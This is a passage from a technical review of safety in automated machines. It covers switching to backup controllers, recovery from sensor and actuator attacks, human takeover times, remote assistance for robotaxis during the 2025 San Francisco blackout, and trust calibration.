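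Margins also cause needless switching. In aviation, needless interventions are called nuisances, and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) warns that they disrupt pilots and erode their trust. To avoid nuisances, Auto GCAS waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up, then uses the strongest manoeuvre allowed. It also stays inactive during landings and aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it.

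Other systems reduce needless switching by using more information, which can itself be wrong. Jäger and colleagues' robot estimates the curvature ahead from nearby points on its path. If it uses few points, noise triggers unnecessary interventions, but using many smooths out sharp bends, so the module may rely on a backup that cannot handle them. Jäger and colleagues used more points on the physical robot to avoid unnecessary interventions, accepting some errors of the second, more dangerous kind.

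A machine near the edge of the region where the backup can recover may switch back and forth many times a second, which wears out its motors and can make it unstable even if each controller is stable alone. The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning to the main controller than for leaving it. In the pendulum, the backup took over when xᵀPx reached 1 and gave control back only when it fell below 0.1. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) instead required the backup to stay in charge for a minimum time. Both remedies keep the machine in its reduced mode for longer than the immediate danger requires. In the later robot, the threshold for returning made no consistent difference, probably because it lay well inside the region where the backup could recover.

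Blending the two commands gradually would avoid sudden switches, but the blend can be worse than either command. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into it.

Switching controllers is hardest when the machine has no safe backup. A fighter jet cannot stop in the air, and it cannot pull up when flying too slowly, so at those speeds Auto GCAS warns the pilot instead of activating. An insulin pump can stop delivering insulin as a backup, but it cannot remove what is already in the body. If glucose is 120 mg/dL and the active insulin will lower it by 80, stopping delivery is too late to prevent hypoglycemia.

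The switching rule is meant to keep the machine out of any state from which the backup controller cannot make it safe. A pump, for example, has to refuse any dose that suspending delivery afterwards could not make safe. This works for dangers that the machine's own commands create, but not when the surroundings change first, as when another car cuts in and leaves less than the stopping distance. The designer can assume that other drivers will always do the worst thing possible, but on a busy road that may leave the car unable to move. If the designer assumes less and a driver does something worse than assumed, the backup can at best reduce the harm. Even stopping can be dangerous for a road vehicle, depending on where it stops.

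## Recovering after an attack or failure

A backup controller can keep a machine safe if it takes over early enough and receives correct readings. After an attack or a failure, it may have to take over late and without correct readings. By the time software detects that a car's position readings are false, the car may already be leaving its lane, and no current reading shows how far it has moved. The software then has to return the car to its lane using only an estimate of the car's state.

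### Choosing the target

*Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines recovery as a return to a target set of physical states, which the designer describes with a condition. Recovery begins when the machine's state does not meet the condition and succeeds when it does. Restarting a car's computer is therefore not a recovery if the car is still heading off the road. The designer can also require the machine to stay in the target set for some time, much as Chen and colleagues' resilience formula requires durability.

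In one example, the target is a stop on the shoulder, defined as a sideways position between 9 and 10 metres and a speed of 0. If the designer left out the speed, a car driving fast along the shoulder would count as recovered.

Bagchi and colleagues recommend "just good enough" recovery, which amounts to preserving only the safety-critical function. They note that a system rarely returns to full function after a perturbation that nobody designed for. A car that only has to reach the shoulder needs steering, brakes and a usable position estimate for perhaps 20 seconds, whereas continuing to its destination would require reliable navigation for the rest of the trip. Whether a recovery is good enough also depends on how long it has to last. Stopping an insulin pump prevents new doses from pushing glucose too low, but the wearer may need insulin again within hours.

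### Shallow and deep recovery

Lu and colleagues found only 30 papers on recovery published from 2014 to 2023 in the conferences and journals they searched, far fewer than on detecting attacks. Sixteen of the papers describe shallow recovery, which repairs corrupted signals while the original controller keeps operating the system. Twelve describe deep recovery, which switches to a dedicated recovery controller that steers the system to a target state. The other two cover supporting questions, such as which of many broken parts to repair first.

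A simple shallow method reduces the influence of a suspicious sensor. Suppose a car's four wheel-speed sensors read 20, 20, 20 and 26 metres per second on a straight road, for an average of 21.5. If a detector flags the fourth sensor and the software cuts its weight to a tenth of the others', the average falls to 20.2. If there is no duplicate sensor, a different type may measure the same quantity. For example, lidar can measure the distance to an obstacle when the camera fails.

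Other shallow methods replace a reading with a forecast from the sensor's past values. One does this whenever a reading differs sharply from earlier readings or from those of neighbouring sensors. Its developers tested it on simulated data with 10% to 60% of the values missing. The method relies on measurements changing smoothly, so it could overwrite a correct reading of a sudden event, such as emergency braking.

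Shallow recovery keeps the original controller working toward its original goal, which may not be the quickest way out of danger. Lu and colleagues consider deep recovery sounder because it aims for a safe state. They present this as an intuition, and researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure how well a recovery works. Deep recovery also makes false alarms more disruptive. A passenger may not notice when a shallow method replaces a good reading with a good estimate, but a needless deep recovery leaves the car stopped on the shoulder.

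### A deep recovery, step by step

Suppose a car is drifting towards the edge of its lane at 0.5 metres per second. When the edge is 0.9 metres away, the lane-position sensor sticks. The controller keeps receiving the same reading and does not correct the drift. A detector raises an alarm 0.4 seconds later.

The recovery software has to determine when the corruption began so that it uses only readings taken before then. Because a detector needs time to gather evidence, readings taken just before the alarm may already be corrupted. Lu and colleagues found only one method for dating the start of a sensor attack, which looks for fluctuations in the weights that a neural network gives to its inputs. A cautious designer could instead discard all readings from the period immediately before the alarm, with the length of that period set to the detector's longest expected delay.

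The next step is to roll the last trusted state forward to the present. The software keeps a record of recent readings and commands, and it feeds the recorded commands through its model of the machine:

x̂(k+1) = A·x̂(k) + B·u(k)

Here x̂ is the estimated state, u is the command, and the matrices A and B describe how the machine moves. For nonlinear machines, a more general function replaces the matrices. The estimated distance to the edge falls by 0.05 metres every 0.1 seconds, from 0.90 metres to 0.70 metres after four steps. The calculation uses no readings taken after the sensor stuck.

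However, errors in the model accumulate. If the car is actually drifting at 0.55 metres per second, the estimate is off by 2 centimetres at the time of the alarm but would be off by half a metre after 10 seconds.

The software also has to calculate the safety deadline, which is the time left before the system could leave the safe set if nothing is done. For this car it is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 seconds from the moment the sensor sticks. Detection takes 0.4 seconds, switching to the recovery controller takes 0.1 and correcting the drift takes 0.8. The total is 1.3 seconds, which is 0.5 seconds within the deadline. If detection took 1.0 second, the total would be 1.9 seconds and the recovery would miss the deadline.

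This comparison is cautious because it assumes the car drifts at full speed until the correction ends. If the drift slowed evenly over the 0.8 seconds, the car with the late alarm would travel 0.75 metres and stay in its lane. A designer can rely on this result only if the model accurately describes how the car responds to steering.

Uncertainty about the distance to the edge and the speed of the drift shortens the deadline. If the edge could be as near as 0.8 metres and the drift as fast as 0.6 metres per second, the deadline is 1.33 seconds, and the 1.3-second recovery barely fits. In more complicated cases, software can compute the reachable set, meaning all the states the system could be in at each moment, and set the deadline at the moment this set first includes an unsafe state.

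Finally, the recovery controller plans a series of commands. In one method that Lu and colleagues describe, it solves this problem:

minimise J(x(1), …, x(T), u(0), …, u(T))

subject to x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t), with every x(t) in the safe set and x(T) in the target set

The plan starts at x(0), the rolled-forward state. The designer chooses the cost J, such as the total steering effort. T is the length of the plan, which has to fit in the time remaining. The designer can also require the machine to stay in the target set for several more steps. The original version used a linear cost. A later version used a quadratic one, which its developers say gives smoother motion. They compared both versions with shallow recovery on five systems, including a turning vehicle, an aircraft and a quadrotor. In each case, the sensor readings were biased, delayed or replayed.

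A longer deadline does not always make recovery easier. If a pump wearer's glucose is 100 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it will reach 70 in 15 minutes. A detector that needs two readings, five minutes apart, takes 10 of those minutes. Stopping insulin delivery has little effect in the remaining five, so recovery depends on the wearer eating sugar.

### Learned and specification-guided recovery

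A designer who has a known model of the system can often prove that a recovery will reach its target. Without one, developers can train a recovery controller, though Lu and colleagues note that such methods usually offer no guarantee. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier examples for robotic vehicles. PID-Piper switches to a neural network when something goes wrong. Its developers trained the network to imitate a PID controller, a common type that responds to the size, build-up and rate of change of an error. SpecGuard uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that meets safety requirements written in signal temporal logic.

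A network that imitates an ordinary controller learns to fly as that controller would have flown with good readings, even when that behaviour is unsafe. A designer can instead specify what the vehicle must avoid, but this helps only if the specification includes the relevant hazard.

Rewards based on a specification can also encourage fast recovery. In another reinforcement-learning method in Lu and colleagues' review, the controller receives the requirement's robustness score at each step until the vehicle meets the requirement, and then a fixed reward larger than any of those scores. If the fixed reward is 10 and a run lasts 20 steps, meeting the requirement after 5 steps and continuing to meet it earns about 150 from the fixed reward, while meeting it after 15 steps earns about 50. The controller therefore learns to recover quickly, which matters when a car has a flat tyre, for example.

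Ortiz and colleagues point out that PID-Piper and SpecGuard both rely on the vehicle's original destination being safe, which it may not be if, for example, a crowd has gathered where a drone was going to land. Their system uses a vision-language model to choose the landing place. Conventional software first finds flat surfaces in the camera image, and the model ranks up to five of them by safety. The drone flies to the top-ranked surface, and the model checks it again before the descent in case a person or vehicle has moved there. They tested the system in a simulated city. The system can adapt to a changing scene, but each query to the model takes up some of the time available before the safety deadline.

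#### ARMOR

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the switch by using one learned controller at all times. The controller works with an encoder, a neural network that summarises the drone's state in a short list of numbers. At first, during training in a simulator, a "teacher" encoder also receives information that no real drone would have, including which sensor is under attack and how large the error is. The controller learns to fly using the teacher's summaries. A "student" encoder then learns to produce similar summaries from only the last 200 time steps of sensor-based estimates. In use, the student replaces the teacher and the controller stays the same.

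ARMOR is closer to shallow than to deep recovery, because it changes the controller's input and has no separate recovery mode. It can act without waiting for an alarm, but it has no safe target to fall back on if the student's summary is wrong.

Dash and colleagues tested ARMOR on one type of simulated quadcopter and compared it with two other methods. HRP uses a learned policy in unsafe zones and a conventional controller elsewhere. RARL trains a policy against a simulated adversary. A flight counted as a success if it ended within 5 metres of its goal, and as a crash if the drone exceeded preset safety limits. Each cell gives the success rate, then the crash rate.

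| Attack | HRP | RARL | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 40%, 50% | 82%, 0% | 87%, 0% |
| Gyroscope | 32%, 60% | 78%, 0% | 83%, 0% |
| Accelerometer | 30%, 50% | 80%, 0% | 83%, 0% |
| Magnetometer | 62%, 15% | 92%, 0% | 94%, 0% |
| Optical flow (motion from camera images) | 46%, 30% | 83%, 0% | 90%, 0% |
| GPS error that grows slowly | 58.5%, 22% | 63.2%, 18.4% | 80.7%, 0% |
| Gyroscope, after training only on GPS attacks | not tested | 0%, 60% | 60%, 0% |
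| GPS, after training only on gyroscope attacks | not tested | 5%, 70% | 70%, 5% |

ARMOR was only slightly better than RARL in the first five rows, and neither crashed. The gap was much larger for slow attacks and for attacks on a sensor left out of training. When the unfamiliar attack hit two sensors at once, ARMOR succeeded in 50% to 55% of flights and crashed in 8% to 10%.

The success rates are hard to interpret. Under GPS attacks, ARMOR strayed from its ideal position by 0.1 metres on average and never crashed, yet 13% of its flights did not end within 5 metres of the goal. Dash and colleagues do not explain why, or say how many flights each rate is based on. Without those numbers, the crash rates of zero do not put an upper limit on the true crash rate. None of the test flights used a real drone.

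#### LASE-AD

Andersson and Dán's method for tracing alarms to sensors is part of a recovery system called LASE-AD. When a sensor becomes too suspicious, the software disables it, goes back to an earlier estimate and recomputes the state from the other sensors' stored readings. This removes errors that the false readings had already caused. The recovery is shallow because the original controller keeps running, using the corrected estimate.

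The pendulum experiments simulated a cart balancing a pole, with 50 runs for each type of attack. The attacks added errors to the wheel sensor alone, to the wheel and motion sensors in overlapping periods, or to the wheel sensor, motion sensor and camera in turn. A run failed if the pole fell. One rival method ignored all sensors after an alarm and relied on the model's predictions. It also received a signal when the attack ended, an advantage that no real system would have.

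Some competing methods withstood a half-second attack, but in the longer attacks every competing method failed in every run, while LASE-AD failed much less often. Relying on a model to predict the state for long is risky, especially with an unstable machine. If a small error in a pole's angle doubles every 0.3 seconds, it grows a thousandfold in three seconds. Even one intact sensor can stop that growth, and LASE-AD did better because it kept using the sensors it had not flagged as compromised.

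A disabled sensor may also be useful again once an attack ends. In the overlapping attack, the version of LASE-AD that only interpreted alarms kept treating the wheel sensor as suspect for some time after its readings became correct. The version that also tested sensors by moving the cart stopped doing so sooner.

### Restarting from clean software

If an attacker takes over the controller's software, repairing the readings is not enough. A restart can remove the intruder if the computer reloads its software from memory the attacker cannot alter, but a car or drone keeps moving while its computer restarts.

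Lu and colleagues describe a Simplex system whose backup controller runs on a protected unit and keeps the machine stable while the main unit restarts. Later work accounts for an attacker who deliberately pushes the machine out of its stable states. The software uses reachability analysis to find intervals in which the machine is certain to remain stable whatever commands the attacker gives, and schedules each restart in an interval long enough to complete it. Scheduled restarts can also remove an undetected intruder.

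A warehouse trolley shows how to set the interval. It stands 4 metres from a wall, and its motors can speed it up or slow it down by at most 1 metre per second squared. Suppose an attacker gains control as soon as the trolley starts running and drives it at the wall, and the motors keep following the last command during the restart. After τ seconds in total, the trolley has travelled τ²/2 metres and needs another τ²/2 to stop, so the designer needs

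τ² ≤ 4

and τ can be at most 2 seconds. If a restart takes 0.5 seconds, it has to begin within 1.5 seconds. If the trolley were already moving towards the wall at 1 metre per second, the restart would have to begin within about 0.6 seconds, so the software has to recalculate the interval after every restart.

If the trolley were 1 metre from the wall, its computer would have to restart after half a second and would spend half its time restarting. After each restart, a simple controller has to move the trolley to a state with more room, so that the normal controller can run for longer before the next restart. The timer that triggers the restart also has to be out of the attacker's reach, or the attacker could postpone the restart.

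A restart does not remove the weakness that let the attacker in or stop false signals from outside. Lu and colleagues describe restarting as fast but warn that it offers little or no guarantee of fixing the underlying problem.

Reloading a learned controller after a failure also reloads any fault in it. *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to correct such faults. The method divides the controller's inputs and outputs into small ranges and searches in simulation for a set of changed responses that would have prevented the failure. If it finds one, the repaired controller is certain to meet the requirement from the same starting state, provided the simulator is exact and the system contains no randomness. The method worked on a standard simulated problem in which a car must climb a hill, but few road vehicles have models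 that exact.

### Lost actuators and broken networks

An attack on a motor leaves the sensor readings correct but changes what the machine does. *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees* (Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas, 2022) simulates an attacker who can set one of a quadrotor's four motors to any thrust that motor can produce. The other three motors could not control height, tilt and rotation at once. The recovery controller therefore maintained height and limited the tilt to about 17 degrees, but let the quadrotor spin, since a spinning quadrotor can still stay in the air.

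The software raised an alarm when the quadrotor approached the edge of its safe set too fast, and it ignored attacks too weak to push the quadrotor out of that set. After an alarm, it used the recovery controller for 0.93 seconds, the maximum assumed length of an attack. The quadrotor stayed near its intended height of 5 metres, but it crashed when the team removed the detector. An older controller, which always acted as if an attack were under way, crashed the quadrotor even when there was no attack.

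Garg and colleagues prove that the quadrotor stays safe if the sensors are intact, the model's error has a known limit, and the attacks don't exceed an assumed length and frequency. The working motors must also be strong enough to counter any thrust from the attacked one. The assumption about attack length may not hold in practice, because a real attacker has no reason to stop after 0.93 seconds.

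Some machines, such as those on a production line, move between a limited number of distinct states. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can switch on actions that the controller has forbidden and who remains in the system after detection. The paper looks for a route to a smaller set of states in which none of the attacker's actions is possible. Disabling every action the controller can block would also be safe, but might halt production. The route has to avoid unsafe and vulnerable states, including any the machine could enter through events the controller cannot prevent. Some systems have no such route, and engineers can check for this before deployment.

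When a communication network fails, the system may have to work without messages until the connection returns. Bagchi and colleagues argue that even a highly connected car needs its own dependable perception, because wireless links can be slow or fail. Control of steering and braking has to stay on board in any case, since both require responses within milliseconds.

One repair method in Lu and colleagues' review repeatedly picks the broken link that would reconnect the most parts of the network. If one link would reconnect 12 roadside sensors and another would reconnect 5, it repairs the link to the 12 first. Another method also accounts for dependencies, repair times and limited resources, so it would restore power to a roadside computer before restarting it. Its developers tested it on 50 simulated failed devices.

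### When the assumptions fail

Around half of the recovery methods that Lu and colleagues reviewed assume linear motion, which may be a fair approximation near a car's normal operating conditions but a poor one in a skid. In a power-grid simulation in their review, a recovery controller with an incorrect map of the grid's working lines failed to keep the current in one line within its limit. A version that also had an incorrect map, but learned part of its model from operating data, kept the current within the limit. Learning is only a partial remedy, because data from normal operation may not describe the machine after a tyre has burst or a motor has failed.

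Detection has to be quick as well as accurate, so the detector's alarm threshold should depend on the safety deadline and the consequences of a needless recovery. The deadline changes during operation. A drone 100 metres up may have several seconds to wait for stronger evidence, whereas one that is about to land may have almost none. ARMOR has no alarm and so needs no threshold, but its developers had to decide which attacks to simulate in training.

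All the methods also need some information that is still correct. Rolling a state forward requires true past readings and an accurate record of commands, LASE-AD needs working sensors, and Ortiz and colleagues' landing system depends on its camera, lidar and actuators being sound. An attack on every sensor would leave only the model's prediction, which may stay accurate for only a few seconds. Handing control to a person does not solve the problem if the display shows the same false readings.

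Attackers could also target the recovery software. Lu and colleagues observe that every paper in their review assumes this software is secure and works as designed. If an attacker could change the stored readings, the software would roll forward from a false state, and the recovery controller could steer a healthy car out of its lane. An attacker who could only trigger false alarms might still force the car to stop repeatedly. Protecting the stored data and recovery code on separate hardware would reduce the risk of tampering, but it would not prevent false alarms caused by corrupted sensors.

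## Levels of human intervention

When a machine cannot handle a situation, the last fallback is often a person. Two easily confused scales describe how people and machines share the work. One measures how much the machine does alone, and the other describes how a person intervenes.

### How much the machine does alone

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. Researchers have proposed six levels for surgical robots as well.

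| Level | Driving | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything, perhaps with warnings | The surgeon controls every movement |
| 1 | The car controls either steering or speed | The robot steadies or guides the surgeon's movements |
| 2 | The car controls both, and the driver supervises constantly | The robot carries out one task, such as a row of stitches, when the surgeon starts it |
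| 3 | The car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver takes over on request | The robot plans a task, and the surgeon chooses or approves the plan |
| 4 | The car drives itself in certain conditions and can reach a safe stop without a driver | The robot makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises |
| 5 | The car drives itself wherever a person could | The robot performs a whole operation alone |

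The same level number can mean different things on the scales for cars and surgical robots. A level 4 car has no driver on standby, but a level 4 surgical robot still has a doctor watching it.

### How a person steps in

Bagchi and colleagues sort human interventions into four kinds. In a supervisory intervention, a person oversees the machine and occasionally adjusts it. An emergency intervention is an immediate response to a critical failure or hazard. A corrective intervention follows the detection of a fault and often requires diagnosis, while a preventive one takes place before anything goes wrong. In the table, the example of the driver avoiding a collision is theirs, and the other examples are based on their definitions.

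| Kind | Transport | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory | A remote worker approves a car's path around a blocked lane | A surgeon watches a robot stitch and adjusts the spacing |
| Emergency | A driver takes control to avoid a collision | A surgeon stops the robot when a blood vessel tears |
| Corrective | A technician realigns a camera after a fault alarm | A nurse clears a blocked tube and restarts an infusion pump |
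| Preventive | A robotaxi company suspends service before a storm | A hospital replaces a ventilator's ageing battery |

A machine's level of automation does not determine which kinds of human intervention it needs. At level 2, the driver supervises the car and must always be ready for an emergency. Passengers in a level 4 car don't have to do either, but the company's staff still repair the car, decide when it should stay off the road and sometimes advise it.

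### The four stages of a takeover

In a takeover, control passes from automation to a human. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. An error at any of these stages can make the takeover fail. For example, a driver may notice an alarm at once but misunderstand it and steer the wrong way.

The drifting car in the last section had a safety deadline of 1.8 seconds from the moment its sensor stuck. Detecting the fault took 0.4 seconds and correcting the drift took 0.8. If the car had alerted a driver instead of switching to a recovery controller, the driver would have had the remaining 0.6 seconds to notice the alert, understand it, choose a response and start to steer.

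Few drivers could do that. The largest body of evidence on how long they need comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, who combined the results of 129 studies. Zhang and colleagues found shorter average takeover times when

- the situation was more urgent,
- the driver was not holding a device such as a phone,
- the driver was not doing another task that required looking away,
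- the driver had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and
- the car gave an alert by sound or vibration, instead of a purely visual one or none.

They found no consistent effect of age.

Drivers take longer to take over when the situation is less urgent, which suggests that they partly choose how long to take. A driver given 10 seconds may check the mirrors before steering, so a long takeover time is not always bad. Drivers also respond faster after earlier takeovers, which suggests that averages from experiments with repeated trials are too optimistic for a driver who last had to take over months ago. A car cannot alert its driver to a fault it has not detected, so drivers get no warning in some of the most dangerous cases.

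### The slow tail

The average takeover time is a poor guide to whether a deadline is safe, because the drivers who crash are mostly the slow ones. In the slides *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) caution that the meta-analysis used each study's mean, so individual drivers may have taken much longer. They describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

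Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and standard deviation of response times were highly correlated. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore tend to make response times vary more, which delays the slowest drivers by more than the average. For illustration, suppose that response times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, and that the standard deviation is always half the mean.

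| Average takeover time (s) | Standard deviation (s) | Drivers who need more than 2 seconds | Time that the slowest 5% exceed (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 41% | 3.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 73% | 5.8 |

With these assumptions, drivers who need 1 second on average would still miss a two-second deadline in about 1 takeover in 23. If the average were 2 seconds and a designer wanted only 1 driver in 1,000 to be late, the car would have to give 7.7 seconds of warning. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 231 metres in that time, so its sensors would have to detect the problem from at least that far away.

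### Touching the wheel and regaining control

A driver who has grabbed the wheel may not have the car under control. Martens and Zhang point out that the meta-analysis measured takeover time, not takeover quality.

Suppose the driver of the drifting car starts to steer 1.5 seconds after the sensor sticks, within the 1.8-second deadline. By then the car has moved 0.75 of the 0.9 metres to the edge of its lane. If the drift then slows evenly to a stop over 0.8 seconds, the car moves another 0.2 metres and crosses the line by 5 centimetres. A startled driver might also steer too hard and send the car across the opposite line.

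A test of takeover quality therefore has to continue after the driver first touches the controls. It can record how far the car strays, how sharply the driver steers and brakes, and how close the car comes to other vehicles. The resilience formula of Chen and colleagues suits such a test because it requires the car to return to its lane in time and then stay there. A driver who overcorrects would fail, even if they took over quickly.

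### Why monitoring weakens the monitor

Bagchi and colleagues note that people perform much worse under high stress or low awareness, particularly when they switch from passive monitoring to active control. Unclear feedback, a poor interface or too little training slows the switch further.

A person supervising an automated car may stop paying attention, because after watching it drive correctly for 200 hours they have little reason to expect a failure in the next two seconds. Their skills also fade, since they rarely brake or steer around small hazards, as manual drivers do every day. The system also tends to hand over the situations it handles worst, so the person faces harder cases with less practice.

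As a result, better automation can bring a smaller gain in safety than its own record suggests. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 1,000 kilometres and its driver fails in 2% of them, which makes 20 failures per million kilometres. An improved car needs a takeover only every 10,000 kilometres, but its driver is now out of practice and fails in 10% of them. That still leaves 10 failures per million kilometres, so a tenfold improvement in the car has only halved the failures. (The rates are invented, and a large enough decline in skill could cancel the gain altogether.)

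Simulator training can supply the missing practice. Power grid operators and air traffic controllers regularly rehearse rare, serious incidents this way. Bagchi and colleagues recommend that training include improvised decisions as well as routine procedures, because a real failure may not match any rehearsed one. They also describe tools that add virtual hazards to live video from a real car, so researchers can study how quickly people respond without exposing them to real ones.

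A machine can shorten the understanding stage by giving the person a handover summary of what has happened so far and what state the machine is in. For an infusion pump, the summary might list the last doses, the time of the alarm and the suspected fault. Such a summary is useful when the person has at least half a minute. A driver who must respond within two seconds needs a sound or a vibration instead, because reading 12 words takes 3 seconds at four words a second.

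Bagchi and colleagues give no figures for how much training or summaries improve a takeover. The meta-analysis provides some evidence that practice helps, since drivers were faster if they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment. The results therefore reveal little about how long the benefit lasts.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

A driverless car has nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so companies employ people who can help from elsewhere. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle over a network. In remote assistance, a person supplies information or advice while the vehicle's own software keeps driving. For example, the assistant might answer a query from the software about whether a lane is closed, or suggest a path around the cones.

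In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that remote assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks can only advise, and that a truck whose request goes unanswered should still make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Six of the companies rule out ordinary remote driving, while Tesla allows it as a last resort. Tesla's operators can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Waymo said its staff had a tool that could move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but that they had used the tool only in training.

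The distinction matters because a remote driver depends on the connection at every moment. If video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, a car moving at 10 metres per second is 3 metres ahead of where the picture shows it, and the driver's command then needs time to travel back. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites research suggesting that a 0.3-second delay can make remote driving dangerous. The report found no research or federal standard that sets a delay limit for remote assistance. The table gives the network delays that the companies disclosed, in milliseconds, with a dash where the report has no figure.

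| Company | Typical delay, one way | Worst delay |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

When a person assists the car, their response time is usually much longer than the network delay. According to Waymo's reply, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car resolves most of its requests before the answer arrives. Waymo's assistants take requests from a common queue instead of watching particular cars, so they avoid the boredom of long monitoring but haven't seen what led up to each request. Motional's reply describes a kind of handover summary, in which the car sends the assistant the context and a proposed plan to approve or change.

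Fatigue still matters when shifts are long. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

Waymo (2026) reported that in February about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. About half of the assistants were in the Philippines, and US staff handled the most complex cases. Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars ask for help, which all seven companies refused to disclose. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but this does not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

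All the companies also say that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. Markey's office questions this, citing a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. This case shows that the check can fail, but not how often. The check is probably weakest when the software requests help because it cannot interpret the scene, as it may then also fail to recognise a wrong answer.

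### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark over nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

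At a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager told city supervisors that most cars crossed the dark junctions without difficulty early in the blackout. As cars met more dark signals towards evening, their requests overloaded the assistants. More than 1,500 robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), and Waymo eventually suspended its service.

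The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times to get cars moved, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

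Staffing that is generous on a normal day can fail in a blackout. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, independently, and each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds. The cars then send about 50 requests a minute, and rarely more than 70. A staff of 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. If a blackout makes 1,000 cars ask within the same minute, the last one waits about seven minutes, even if no other car needs help. Answering all of them within a minute would take 500 assistants.

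A few human assistants can serve many cars as long as the cars need help at different times, but in a blackout they all need help with the same problem at once. Redundant sensors that share a power supply have the same weakness. Each waiting car can also block others, which may then need help too.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce its cars' need for human help during outages. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes the company's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, as saying that Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance." The company also said that it had given its hotline staff more training, begun to sort problems by priority and improved its staffing for major incidents. It did not tell the supervisors how many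 people it had added and would not commit to linking its software to the city's notices to avoid an area. A 2024 state law gave operators until July 1, 2026, to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

Cars that no longer ask an assistant to confirm a crossing lose a safeguard, since a second opinion may sometimes have kept a car from crossing at the wrong moment. KQED reports that, according to Waymo, the 7,000 crossings took place without incident. By the 3/n rule, the incident rate would be below about 1 in 2,300 crossings if the crossings were independent. But Waymo did not separate the crossings that an assistant had confirmed from those the cars made alone, and the cars probably asked for help at the harder junctions. The incident rate for cars that no longer ask may therefore be higher than this bound.

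The update also covers only one kind of event. An earthquake or a flood could leave cars across the whole fleet needing help with a different problem, and safety would then depend on what they do while they wait. In theory, a level 4 car that cannot continue its trip reaches a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without human help. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who has worked on the definition, argues that the jams show why it needs a minimum standard. Smith explains in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a system counts as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for assistance. A car stopped in the middle of a junction is stable, but it may block an ambulance.

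## Trust calibration and explanation

The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on an automated navigation system after it had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, cite both cases as failures of trust. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation where the person could be harmed.

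Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. Lee and See call the opposite "distrust", while Bagchi and colleagues call it "undertrust".

A person's trust can match a system's average capability and still be wrong in every situation. Suppose a car drives well on dry roads and badly in snow, and its driver trusts it moderately in both conditions. In Lee and See's terms, this driver's trust has poor resolution, because a large change in capability produces little change in trust. They also describe functional specificity, meaning that trust differs between functions. For example, a driver might reasonably trust a car to keep to its lane but not to stop for a parked vehicle.

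### Stated trust and observed reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and whether trust leads to reliance depends on other factors. Lee and See mention workload, self-confidence and lack of time. A nurse may trust an infusion pump's automatic mode but be too busy to set it up.

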